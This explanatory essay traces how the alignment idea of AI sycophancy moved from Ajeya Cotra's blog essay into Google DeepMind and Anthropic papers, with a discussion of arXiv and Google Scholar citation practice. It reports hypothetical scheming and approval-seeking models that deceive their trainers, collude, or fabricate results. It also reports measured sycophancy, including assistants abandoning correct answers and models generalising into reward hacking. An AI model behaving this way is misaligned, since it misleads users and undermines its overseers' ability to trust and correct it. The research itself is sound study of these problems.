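# How papers from frontier AI laboratories turn forum ideas into citable research, and who gets the credit

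## How alignment ideas are published and why forum posts are hard to cite

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of its theory started outside universities and journals. Researchers, staff of small non-profit institutes and amateurs wrote essays on web forums and personal blogs, and readers argued with them in the comments. Later Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the "frontier laboratories" that build the most capable systems, tested several of these ideas or restated them in papers with abstracts and reference lists. Academic authors who use the ideas today often cite the laboratories' papers, but don't always cite the essays.

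An idea that spreads in this way passes through a chain of texts:

origin text → laboratory paper → later papers

The *origin text* is the essay or forum post in which someone first set out the idea, or its name, for the alignment community. The *laboratory paper* is a paper or report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI that tests or restates the idea in citable form. A *later paper* is any paper that takes up the idea after the laboratory paper appears. The laboratory paper may not cite the origin text, or it may cite it but later papers may cite only the laboratory paper. In both cases the laboratory paper becomes a *citation intermediary*, a work that later papers cite for an idea in place of the text the idea came from.

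Five cases follow this chain. The first is sycophancy, in which a model seeks a person's approval in unwanted ways. The second is a group of forum concepts that Anthropic tested with questions written by a language model. The third is deceptive alignment, the hypothesis that a model could behave well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. The fourth is sandwiching, a proposal for studying how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. The fifth is the view of language models as simulators of characters.

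### The venues

LessWrong is a public discussion site for essays, many of them about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and many of its users write under pseudonyms. The Alignment Forum, a moderated sister site for technical posts on alignment, replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. The LessWrong team announced a beta version on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October, according to the EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement. Arnold wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that alignment researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum", while Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, stressed the wish to help newcomers start technical research. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments by the site's third year.

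The founders of the AI Alignment Forum said that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but that an online forum seemed to offer faster and more comprehensive peer review, according to a passage reproduced in the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. They may well be right, since an argument can get tougher scrutiny in a long comment thread than from two conference referees. But the thread ends without a verdict that an outsider would recognise, and the post looks the same afterwards as one that nobody examined. Some people in the field now want a journal as well. *An Alignment Journal* announces one that is philanthropically funded and has an editorial board from the alignment community. Geoffrey Irving, Chief Scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, sits on its advisory board.

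Outside the forums, some authors keep personal blogs. The laboratories publish reports and shorter posts on their own websites, without outside review, and put many of them on arXiv. Machine-learning researchers also submit to peer-reviewed conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which have roughly the same standing as journals in other fields.

arXiv matters most for what follows. It is a free server for preprints, which Physics Today defines as scientific manuscripts without peer review, and for papers that a refereed journal has already accepted. It began in 1991 with about ten submissions a month and now receives 24,000 in an average month, according to its *Spinout FAQ*, which explains why arXiv left Cornell University in July 2026 to become an independent organisation. Greg Morrisett, who oversaw arXiv at Cornell Tech, told FQxI that journalists often take an arXiv paper as gospel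 because its appearance there has the "imprimatur of being official in some way". He also described the standard for acceptance: to a first approximation, "if it looks and smells like a scientific paper", arXiv will probably take it. A forum post usually doesn't look like one.

### What makes a text citable

Scholars can cite a forum post by its web address, and some do, but in practice a text collects citations when it has a stable record, a named author, an entry in the indexes that researchers search, and a visible count of earlier citations.

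Papers on arXiv are more permanent than forum posts. Once arXiv announces a paper, it becomes part of the permanent record, and arXiv considers removing it only if the submitter had no legal right to post it. Forum users can rewrite their posts or take them down. Pseudonymous posts are also awkward to cite because they give a username where the reference format expects a surname. A LessWrong developer has called this problem awkward and hard to solve, and another user suggested telling authors that using a real name makes a citation more likely.

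Google Scholar, a search engine for academic literature, builds its index with software that visits websites and extracts titles, authors and references. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require that a site consist mainly of scholarly articles, which include technical reports and preprints but not magazine articles or editorials. Each article needs its own web address, and each page should carry tags, lines of code hidden from readers, that give the title, at least the first author's full name, and the year. If any of the three is missing, the software treats the page as if it had no tags and tries to work out the details from the layout. The software also cannot join sections of a single paper that are in separate files, which is a problem for forum writers, who often publish long arguments as a "sequence" of posts.

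To count citations, Google Scholar's software looks for formal, numbered entries in a section with a heading such as "References" or "Bibliography". Forum authors mostly credit one another with links in the running text. Such a link takes the reader straight to the source, but by these rules it would add nothing to a citation count. Formal papers also benefit because Google Scholar groups the preprint, conference and journal versions of a work to improve its ranking, according to its *Publisher Support* page.

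The compilers of a bibliography of AI safety research ran into the problem around the end of 2020. Of the 358 web items in their database, 106 were posts from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the EA Forum. None of these collected citations on Google Scholar, so the compilers wanted data on comments and upvotes to help them find the notable ones. (They admitted that their selection of web items had been fairly random, so the proportions mean little.)

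In January 2023, LessWrong users discussed how to make posts easier to cite. The first suggestion was a button that produces a ready-made reference, like the one on the mathematics site MathOverflow. One participant replied that this would be mildly useful but that getting Google Scholar to index the posts would help more, and that he had no idea how to do it. Gwern Branwen, who publishes long essays on his own site, gwern.net, knew how. He had copied a small set of tags from the physicist Michael Nielsen's websites, which he knew appeared in Google Scholar. The tags gave the title, author, publication date and address of the full text, along with a few general-purpose labels. Branwen wasn't sure which of them were necessary. He also periodically merged, by hand, entries that Google Scholar had wrongly split into different works.

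His success suggests that Google applies the rule about scholarly content loosely, at least to a personal site with long, heavily referenced essays. It is unclear whether Google would do the same for a forum with roughly a hundred thousand posts of every kind. The forums do not seem to have tried. In a later exchange, a LessWrong user was still asking for a citation tool, and argued that the lack of one helps explain why policy reports largely ignore research on the two sites. Someone speaking for the site replied that a menu entry for citations seemed reasonable and that the site would accept the code if a volunteer wrote it. The participants still spoke of Google Scholar tags as something the site might add one day.

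In a 2022 discussion of whether forum authors should use arXiv, a former research consultant who had prepared evidence summaries for government and industry reported that work outside Google Scholar and the publication repositories was almost always excluded. Indexing matters less for readers who search the web. A sceptic in the same discussion pointed out that a web search on an AI safety topic already returns LessWrong and the Alignment Forum first, and that a PDF is less convenient to read than a post.

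### The price of a preprint

The obvious remedy is to turn the post into a preprint, but estimates of the work involved vary widely. David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv in 2022, none of them in computer science, said that submitting a finished paper usually took him under 15 minutes.

David Manheim took several alignment texts through the whole process. One, based on a post by Scott Garrabrant, classified the ways Goodhart's law operates. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim, Garrabrant and their helpers spent a combined hundred or so further hours extending the post, typesetting it, drawing diagrams and polishing the text. The paper received 7 citations in its first year and 50 more by 2022.

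Better figures exist for a post by Issa Rice about why people work on agent foundations, a theoretical branch of alignment research. Rice guessed that writing the post took less than 20 hours, not counting reading and thinking for an earlier project, and logged 89 hours converting it into a paper. Manheim estimated that he spent another 20 to 60 hours on the conversion, and was surprised that the total was closer to 150. Even by the lowest estimate, the conversion took more than five times as long as writing the post. Manheim thought the additional text, figures and citations improved the work, but the more scholarly style and the struggle with page margins did not.

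Some authors reformatted their forum posts for arXiv and were still rejected. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, had posted an analysis of "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. He first printed the post to a PDF, which arXiv rejected. He then paid someone about $200 to typeset it in LaTeX, the format arXiv prefers, and arXiv rejected that version too, without explanation. The content was probably not the problem, since an arXiv moderator apparently thought well of it, according to the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks blamed the formatting, which may explain the first rejection but hardly explains the second. Steven Byrnes hired help to convert his series on brain-like artificial intelligence, and arXiv rejected it as well. He could only guess whether the reason was the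 layout, the casual tone with its funny pictures or the mixture of disciplines, and he put the series on another repository, OSF. Another author got a paper accepted by printing a Word document to PDF and making it look typeset.

Hendrycks himself did not want most posts on arXiv. He feared that a stream of loose essays would annoy the moderators, and his rule of thumb was that a text that took less than 300 hours to create probably shouldn't go there. Rice's paper would not have met that standard.

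### arXiv's rules for outsiders

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with doctorates or equivalent degrees who check whether a submission is of scholarly interest and has the proper form, including a sufficiently neutral tone. They do not review it as referees would. Among the things they typically turn down, *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work. Many origin texts fit at least one of these descriptions. An essay that names a danger nobody has yet observed, or suggests an experiment nobody has yet run, is close to being an opinion piece or a research proposal by definition.

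In October 2025 arXiv tightened its practice in computer science. *Attention Authors* (2025) requires review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers (arguments for a point of view) to pass peer review at a journal or conference before submission to arXiv. 404 Media reported that submitters must document this, and that arXiv had been receiving hundreds of review articles a month, which language models had made easy to produce. The Decoder noted that the rule was technically not new, because arXiv had never officially accepted either type and moderators had let some through at their discretion. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, are unaffected. A conceptual essay on alignment could count as either a position paper or ordinary research, and the moderators decide which.

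arXiv also changed who may submit. Until January 2026, an email address from a reputable research institution was enough for a first submission. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that since 21 January, people who have not posted in a section before need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. arXiv's page for mathematics, *Math Endorsement*, also describes automatic endorsement for people who have an institutional address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted. If computer science works the same way, this route is open to a newcomer at a university who writes a first paper with a colleague, but not to an independent writer.

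An independent writer has to persuade a stranger to endorse them on arXiv. Martin Monperrus, a researcher who receives many such requests, has published a three-step procedure for them. The first step is a verified LinkedIn profile, which rules out anyone who wants to keep a pseudonym. One astronomer refuses every request. Insiders also cannot easily post for others, an idea raised in the 2022 discussion, because arXiv tells endorsers to support only people who submit their own work and limits each author to two new submissions a month.

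These rules respond to pressure on arXiv, which received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, twice the 2020 figure, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Authors who submit unchecked language model output now risk a one-year ban, after which arXiv will take their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them. CERN Courier (2026) gives invented references as an example of evidence that would trigger the ban.

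The current rules favor laboratory researchers over outsiders who write conceptual essays. A laboratory researcher reporting an experiment has the right type of text and usually has colleagues who can endorse it, while the outsider whose essay suggested the experiment may have neither. However, the rules cannot explain why the writers in the five cases chose forums and blogs, because those cases began when an academic address would still have been enough and moderators let some position papers through. Writers can also get into the index without arXiv. Google Scholar advises individual authors to put a PDF on their own website, with the title in large type, the names beneath it and a bibliography at the end, and expects its software to find the file within several weeks. That would give an essay a record and a citation count, though not the official air that Morrisett described.

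## Sycophancy from Ajeya Cotra's essay to laboratory experiments

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people for personal gain. Researchers who apply the word to language models usually mean that a model agrees with or praises its user without good reason. But Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, used it for a model that has learned to pursue human approval as its goal and would deceive people to get it. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic cited her essay in papers that measured sycophancy in existing models.

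### Saints, Sycophants and Schemers

Ajeya Cotra had earlier worked on forecasting when AI might transform the world and on how the grant-maker Open Philanthropy could divide its budget, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed her for its podcast. Her essay appeared on 21 September 2021 on Cold Takes, the blog of Holden Karnofsky, who introduced it as a guest post by a colleague. The EA Forum carries a copy. One reader there could not tell whether Cotra or Karnofsky was the author before clicking through to the blog, and suggested a note at the top, which the copy now has. The idea is "forum-born" only in a loose sense, because it started on a blog, in an essay for readers who might know nothing about machine learning, although Cotra sent them to the Alignment Forum for the arguments about whether models will have goals at all.

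Cotra starts from the fact that nobody writes a deep learning model by hand. Training begins with a network whose connections have random strengths. An automatic procedure then shows it millions of examples, scores its output and adjusts the connections in whatever direction would have raised the score. The resulting model performs well, but its developers usually know very little about how. Cotra illustrated the problem with an invented object, the "thneeb". People who have seen several red thneebs of the same shape will probably expect the next one to have that shape, whereas a neural network will more likely identify it by colour. Both rules fit the training examples perfectly, and once training has produced a rule that works, there is little pressure to replace it. Cotra argued that a powerful model could acquire the wrong goal in the same way, because several goals would lead to the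 same good scores.

In her main analogy, an eight-year-old with no trusted adults inherits a trillion-dollar company. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make. There are no résumés or references, so the child can judge applicants only by an interview or work trial that the child designs. Some applicants are "Saints", who sincerely want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are "Sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are "Schemers", who have their own plans and want access to the money.

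Cotra considered three tests the child might try. The child could ask the applicants to explain their strategies, but could not tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good. Choosing the applicant whose decisions most resemble the child's own would favour somebody who runs a company the way an eight-year-old would. The child could also give each applicant temporary control and keep whoever produced the most happiness or the most dollars in the bank account, but a Sycophant or a Schemer could arrange for either. In the analogy, the child represents the people who train a powerful model, and the hiring process represents training. The trainers can observe only outward behaviour, and all three kinds of model behave well during training.

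Sycophant models, in Cotra's words, "very literally and single-mindedly pursue human approval". They are dangerous because people make mistakes about what to approve. A financial adviser model that earns approval by making its customers money might put them into Ponzi schemes, because the returns look excellent. A biotechnology model that earns approval for developing vaccines quickly might secretly release pathogens it already understands, so that it can develop the countermeasures very fast. A journalism model might fabricate stories and video interviews to support them. People would discover and punish some of these tricks, but Cotra thought it very unclear whether the punishment would turn the model into a Saint or teach it to hide its tricks better.

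A Schemer has a goal other than approval, and seeks approval only while people control it. This idea is close to deceptive alignment and has its own history.

Cotra did not claim that training would produce any of this. She reported that some optimists found the analogy too anthropomorphic and expected advanced models to be more like tools, or to act largely out of habit. Optimists also tended to think that a model rewarded for honest answers where people can check them would probably answer honestly where people can't. Pessimists thought Schemers were the most likely outcome. The two camps also disagreed about whether Sycophants could be useful. Optimists hoped to reward them for reporting other models' misbehaviour, but pessimists replied that most models would be Schemers, which would not seek approval and would do better by cooperating with one another.

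Cotra's essay made its case by argument alone. None of her three examples of Sycophant models involves a model agreeing with someone's opinion, which is the behavior the laboratories later measured. The closest example in the essay is the manager who decides everything as an eight-year-old would.

### Google DeepMind's false sums

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that language models tend to repeat the views of users who introduce themselves and state an opinion. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM models on three of the Anthropic question sets, which cover philosophy, politics and research into language processing. The questions have no correct answer, so they measured how often a model chose the option that matched the user's view. When the prompt did not include the user's opinion,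 the models showed no preference for those options.

The PaLM models ranged from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion to the 62-billion model, and by a further 10.0% from there to the 540-billion model. It also rose with instruction tuning, which is additional training that teaches a model to follow written instructions. The smallest instruction-tuned model repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than its untuned version.

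These numbers fit Cotra's story less well than they first appear to. In her account, a model becomes a Sycophant because people reward it for pleasing them. But the base PaLM models had not been trained on human ratings, yet the larger ones were more sycophantic than the smaller ones. Wei and colleagues offered tentative explanations that don't require a model to seek approval. They found no clear reason for the effect of size, but guessed that larger models are better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. They thought instruction tuning might have an effect because its training data might not teach a model to distinguish an opinion from an instruction.

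A model that agrees with a user about politics may be pliable without being wrong. To test whether models would also endorse statements they could recognise as false, Wei and colleagues wrote 2,500 false addition statements. In one, a user introduces himself as a professor of mathematics and agrees that 1 + 1 = 956446. With no opinion in the prompt, all the instruction-tuned models except the smallest rejected such statements close to 100% of the time. When the user endorsed the statement, the models tended to endorse it too. This was a useful addition to the earlier tests because it separates sycophancy from ignorance.

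To reduce sycophancy, Wei and colleagues trained the models on examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the answer. They turned labelled sentences from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, for instance that "this movie is great" is, or is not, positive sentiment. They put each claim into a prompt from an invented professor who agrees or disagrees with it at random. They also removed every claim that the model got wrong when no opinion was present, reasoning that a model that does not know the truth cannot learn that the truth is independent of the user's opinion. The additional training took only about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

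Afterwards the models matched the user's view on the opinion questions between 4.7% and 10.0% less often. On the false sums the larger models scored close to perfect whatever the user thought, although the training data contained no mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with every false statement, possibly because it had only been guessing before and the filter could not work on guesses. Wei and colleagues left out true sums because the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognise them even without a user's opinion. The experiment therefore does not show whether the treated models still agree with a user who is right about arithmetic. Wei and colleagues also used only one prompt format.

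Wei and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that production models such as ChatGPT and Bard had not shown significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments. If that result had held up, sycophancy would have been a defect of research models, one that ordinary product development removes.

### Anthropic's four tests on commercial assistants

Later in 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants then in use for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*: Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. Perez, who had led the 2022 work, supervised the project. The earlier tests had mostly relied on multiple-choice questions in which users stated their views, and the Anthropic team wanted tasks closer to real use.

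In the first task they asked the assistants for comments on a mathematical solution, an argument or a poem. They then repeated the request with an added sentence such as "I really like the argument" or "I did not write the poem", and had GPT-4 judge whether the new comments were more positive than the original ones. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and harsher when the user claimed to dislike it.

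In the second task, the user challenged the assistant's answer to a factual question by replying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Because an assistant can apologize without changing its answer, Sharma and colleagues separately counted how often assistants replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one. The assistants did this too, sometimes after stating high confidence in the first answer.

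In the third task, the user suggested an answer to a trivia question while saying they were "really not sure". A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27%, affecting Llama 2 the most and GPT-4 the least. In the fourth, the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The team took 15 poems that the assistants could attribute correctly when asked and paired them with other poets to make 300 prompts. The assistants often went along with the error, for example by discussing John Donne's "Song" as a work by Sylvia Plath.

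Some of this behaviour is hard to fault, since a person asked "Are you sure?" may reasonably reconsider. Sharma and colleagues accepted that how far a model should defer to its user is "a nuanced question". The poem task is a clearer case of sycophancy, because the assistants could name the right poet and the user had offered no evidence for the wrong one.

### What the preference data reward

Cotra had blamed the fallible people who rate responses, and Sharma and colleagues set out to test that part of her argument. A laboratory that uses reinforcement learning from human feedback first asks crowd-workers to choose the better of two responses, many thousands of times. It trains a second network, the preference model, to predict their choices, and then trains the assistant towards responses that the preference model scores highly. If the crowd-workers favour agreement, the assistant can learn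 to agree too.

The team drew 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's published dataset of crowd-workers' choices. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, assertive or empathetic, and which better matched the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options, which gives each feature a weight. For each pair, the regression adds the weights of the features on which the first response ranks higher and subtracts the weights of those on which the second does. It then converts the total into the probability that the crowd-worker preferred the first response, so that a total of zero gives an even chance.

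Fitting the regression means finding the weights that best predict the crowd-workers' choices. Because the regression includes all 23 features together, the weight on matching the user's beliefs estimates how much agreement affects the choice when the other 22 features are equal. The regression was Bayesian. It started by assuming that each weight is probably small and equally likely to count for or against a response, and it produced a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single figure.

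The regression predicted the crowd-worker's choice 71.3% of the time on pairs it had not seen. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time, so the 23 features seem to capture most of what can be predicted. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the first. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to roughly 56%. Truthfulness also counted in a response's favour. Any errors GPT-4 made in labelling the features would have affected the regression's weights.

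The team next examined Claude 2's preference model by generating up to 32 responses to each prompt and keeping the one it scored highest. With stronger selection, the assistant deferred less to wrong suggestions and repeated users' misattributions of poems less often. If the preference model simply rewarded agreement, every form of sycophancy should have become worse. The results were less sycophantic still when the same model scored responses after a prompt in which the user asks for truthful answers, so the ordinary version was passing over some more truthful responses. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both increased. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier stages of training probably contribute as well.

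Their last experiment comes closest to the eight-year-old's predicament. They collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, compared a correction with a persuasive response that endorsed the error. The preference model scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favored the falsehood in 45% of cases. Crowd-workers without internet access also mostly preferred the explained correction, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so they chose false answers because they found them convincing, not out of vanity.

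The evidence therefore partly supports Cotra's mechanism. Human judgements reward agreement a little, and people approve of convincing errors that they cannot check. These experiments don't establish that human feedback is the main cause of sycophancy, and the PaLM results point to other causes. But when Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related subjects for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, 88.7% agreed that reinforcement learning from human feedback or similar preference training is the primary cause.

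### How the two papers credit the essay

Wei and colleagues cite Cotra twice, both times in the introduction. They first cite her alongside a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others for the risk that a model exploits the preferences of human raters, a general worry that predates her essay. They then cite her, Perez and colleagues, and a third paper in support of their definition of sycophancy as giving the user's preferred answer "in order to look favorable" even when it is incorrect. The abstract names only Perez and colleagues. The related-work passage on sycophancy begins with them and adds a study of ChatGPT, but does not mention Cotra.

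Both omissions have a fair reason. The abstract mentions Perez and colleagues as the source of the three question sets, and the related-work passage is about experimental findings, and Cotra had none. But people often read an abstract and skim the related work, and anyone who read Wei and colleagues that way would conclude that the subject began at Anthropic in 2022.

Sharma and colleagues give Cotra more credit. In the introduction they cite her alone for the hypothesis that training on human judgements can produce answers that appeal to people but are flawed. They then present their study as a test of whether flaws in human preferences cause sycophancy "as Cotra (2021) and Perez et al. (2022) hypothesize", and they define sycophancy "following Cotra (2021) and Perez et al. (2022)". In the related-work section they write that "Cotra (2021) raised concerns about sycophancy" and that Perez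 and colleagues then demonstrated it. They also thank her and others in the acknowledgements for feedback and discussions.

The paper's reference list gives Cotra's full name and her essay's title, month and web address, with the words "Blog post on Cold Takes", which shows that a blog post can be referenced properly. The entry for a forum post by Nina Rimsky is less careful. It has a date and an address but no title, only the words "Blog post on the AI Alignment Forum". The paper's citation of "Cotra, 2021" for sandwiching is also a mistake, because she proposed sandwiching in a different essay and the reference list contains only the one from Cold Takes.

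### From motive to output

Sharma and colleagues use the word in two senses. In the background section, where they credit Cotra, sycophancy is the phenomenon in which a model "seeks human approval in unwanted ways". In the abstract, which cites nobody, it is the behaviour of giving responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, and this is what the experiments measure. The behavioural sense caught on. *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, a 2026 paper on measuring how people perceive the trait, quotes Cotra's description of Sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term, but gives the behavioural version, under Sharma's name, as the popular definition. The line it quotes from Cotra describes the applicants for the child's company. She wrote that the models themselves pursue approval.

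Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and found that early writing on AI safety, including Cotra's, often kept the "agentive framing" of the everyday word. More recent research has largely set motives aside, partly out of necessity. Experimenters can count how often a model abandons a correct answer, but in most studies they can't directly observe its intent. Ye and colleagues leave motives out for the same reason.

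The two meanings, however, apply to different models. A model that agrees with users because it imitates polite conversation in its training text is sycophantic by the behavioural definition, though it may have no goal. Cotra's financial adviser could never agree with a false statement, pass all four of Anthropic's tests and still hide its customers' losses. A Schemer could pass or fail the tests, depending on whether candour or flattery helped it through training. Cotra argued that behaviour in training does not reveal a model's motive, so a behavioural test can't settle the question she raised. Sharma and colleagues partly avoided this problem by examining what the raters reward, which shows what training encourages but not which goals the model has learned.

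Recent definitions of sycophancy depend even less on a model's motives. *Pander Score* (2026) focuses on factual claims and counts a model as pandering when its support for a claim follows the user's apparent stance beyond what any new evidence from the user would justify. This standard is careful because it allows a model to change its answer for a good reason. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) studies how users are affected by an assistant that the researchers designed to agree with people and support their views. In Cotra's terms, such an assistant might only be following instructions.

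Without a motive in the definition, researchers have had to decide which outputs count as sycophancy, and they have decided differently. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with models that openly give up a correct answer in favour of a user's error. Others looked at praise, emotional validation or one-sided framing. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on one that tests whether models validate people who ask for personal advice. The experts in the survey agreed almost unanimously that sycophancy is a significant problem but disagreed widely about which behaviours qualify. They gave their highest rating to a model that abandons a correct position when the user pushes back, which is what Sharma and colleagues had tested with "Are you sure?"

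Ye and colleagues also describe 2024 experiments by Carson Denison and others that are closer to Cotra's original worry than a chatbot giving the wrong poet's name. In them, models that had learned to seek approval in simple conversations went on to pursue reward in more strategic ways, and standard harmlessness training did not reliably prevent this.

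## Whom later sycophancy papers cite

The review that Ye and colleagues published in May 2026 covers much of the research that followed the laboratories' papers. The team searched Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library, arXiv and OSF for "sycophancy" together with terms such as "AI" and "LLM", and added papers they knew or other researchers recommended. To qualify, a paper had to use the word for a model's behaviour and include a definition, a measurement or clear examples. The 70 papers in the review date from 2023 to 2026, so Cotra's 2021 essay is not among them.

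Ye and colleagues sorted the papers by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or more subtly, such as through tone, framing or omission. A paper can fall into several categories. Two members of the team sorted each paper independently and agreed 88.3% of the time.

| | Checkable claims | Opinions and values | User's traits | User's emotions |
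|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 44 papers | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Subtle | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

In the survey, 106 experts rated 24 descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Most of the experts worked at universities, and 47 had written one of the reviewed papers. Consistency, where 1 is perfect, was 0.960 for the group's average ratings but only 0.184 for a single expert's. The group's ranking of the behaviours is therefore stable, even though one expert's ratings are a poor predictor of another's.

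Much of the disagreement was about behaviour towards the user as a person. The experts rated unwarranted praise 1.74 on average, but deferential language only 0.21. They rated open agreement with a user's position (1.13 on average) almost the same as subtle agreement (1.20). Legislators have added a definition based on likely effect rather than motive or output. A California bill, SB 1119, defines behaviour as "excessively sycophantic" if it is likely to impair the user's autonomy or decisions.

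Researchers agree so little on what "sycophancy" covers that no single text is the obvious one to cite for it. Ye and colleagues begin their paper by citing Perez, Sharma and Wei for experiments, benchmarks and remedies. They cite Cotra once in the main text, next to Denison's 2024 experiments, as an example of "early AI safety discourse" that treated sycophancy as strategic or deceptive.

The review by Ye and colleagues describes Cotra's Sycophants fairly but leaves out half of her argument. Cotra proposed in 2021 that training on human approval causes sycophancy. The review presents this explanation as "subsequent work", later than the first measurements, and cites Wei and colleagues for it. It thus credits her with the motive but not with the mechanism, which most of the surveyed experts accept as the primary cause.

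The reference gives the source as "Cold Takes, 21", which makes the blog look like a journal in its twenty-first volume. The number probably comes from the essay's publication date, the 21st of the month.

### Five papers from the review's reference list

Five papers that Ye and colleagues list, published between November 2023 and May 2025, all credit work from the laboratories. Only one also cites Cotra, for the hypothesis that models might become sycophantic.

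The sample is small and not random, so it cannot show how often sycophancy papers in general cite Cotra. Even if half of them did, there would be about a 19% chance of finding at most one that cited her in a random sample of five. The count does make it unlikely that nearly all of them cite her. The sample is more useful for showing which ideas each paper took and whom it credited.

*Are You Sure?*, a 2023 Salesforce paper by Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, reports on 67,640 short conversations in which a simulated user questions a model's answer. The ten models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 7 points when the user asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by about 23 when the user said "I don't think so, are you sure?" Laban and colleagues wrote that Perez and colleagues "first pointed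 out the phenomenon of sycophancy in LLMs". The attribution is defensible, because Cotra described models that nobody had yet built, and Perez and colleagues observed the behaviour in real ones.

*When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2023) credits the same Anthropic paper, by Perez and colleagues, with "introducing the concept of sycophancy". That is harder to defend, because Cotra's essay had appeared more than a year earlier. Ranaldi and Pucci's own experiments, however, owe much more to the laboratories than to her. They reused Anthropic's three sets of opinion questions and expanded Sharma's poem test to 600 prompts by pairing ten English poems with 60 wrong authors, some of them poets and others public figures from different fields. The models were more likely to accept a wrong poet than a wrong public figure. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a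 question with a definite solution, the stronger models mostly ignored it.

An appendix to one later sycophancy paper has a table comparing it with earlier work, with columns for tasks and models. The rows are Perez, Wei, Sharma and "Ours". An essay that tested no models would not fit in such a table, even if its author thought of the problem first.

### The hypothesis changes hands

Both papers discuss Cotra's explanation of sycophancy, although their measurements did not depend on her essay. Both appeared within weeks of Sharma and colleagues' paper and credit the explanation to it. Laban and colleagues wrote that Sharma and colleagues "hypothesize" that sycophancy comes from biases in the human feedback used for training, and Ranaldi and Pucci described the link to human feedback "as hypothesized in" Sharma's paper. Sharma and colleagues had tested the idea, but they credited it to Cotra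 and Perez.

Laban and colleagues raised the hypothesis mainly to question it. They had found sycophancy in every model they tested, although many of them do not share training data, and they wondered whether some of it comes from the text that models learn from before any human feedback. They also suggested a simpler cause. Training conversations may contain few challenges from users, mostly where the model was wrong, so the model would learn to give way whenever someone objects. To explore this, they trained a small model on 10,000 artificial conversations, half requiring it to change its answer and half to keep it. In the best version, which also mixed in ordinary instructions, the loss of accuracy fell by 60%.

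Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, came closest to Cotra's argument without citing her. They did the work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, an alignment research group, so this is not a case of outsiders who had never come across the forums. They wanted to reduce sycophancy without relying on human raters to notice it, which is the difficulty that Cotra's eight-year-old heir faces with a flattering applicant. Papadatos and Freedman trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise sycophancy from the internal activity of the reward model (another name for a preference model), and then subtracted a penalty from its score:

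new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. To test the method, the researchers had a language model write up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the one with the highest reward. Under the original reward, choosing from more comments made the chosen comment more sycophantic, meaning that its tone depended more on whether the user claimed to like the poem. Under the new reward, choosing from more comments made it less sycophantic.

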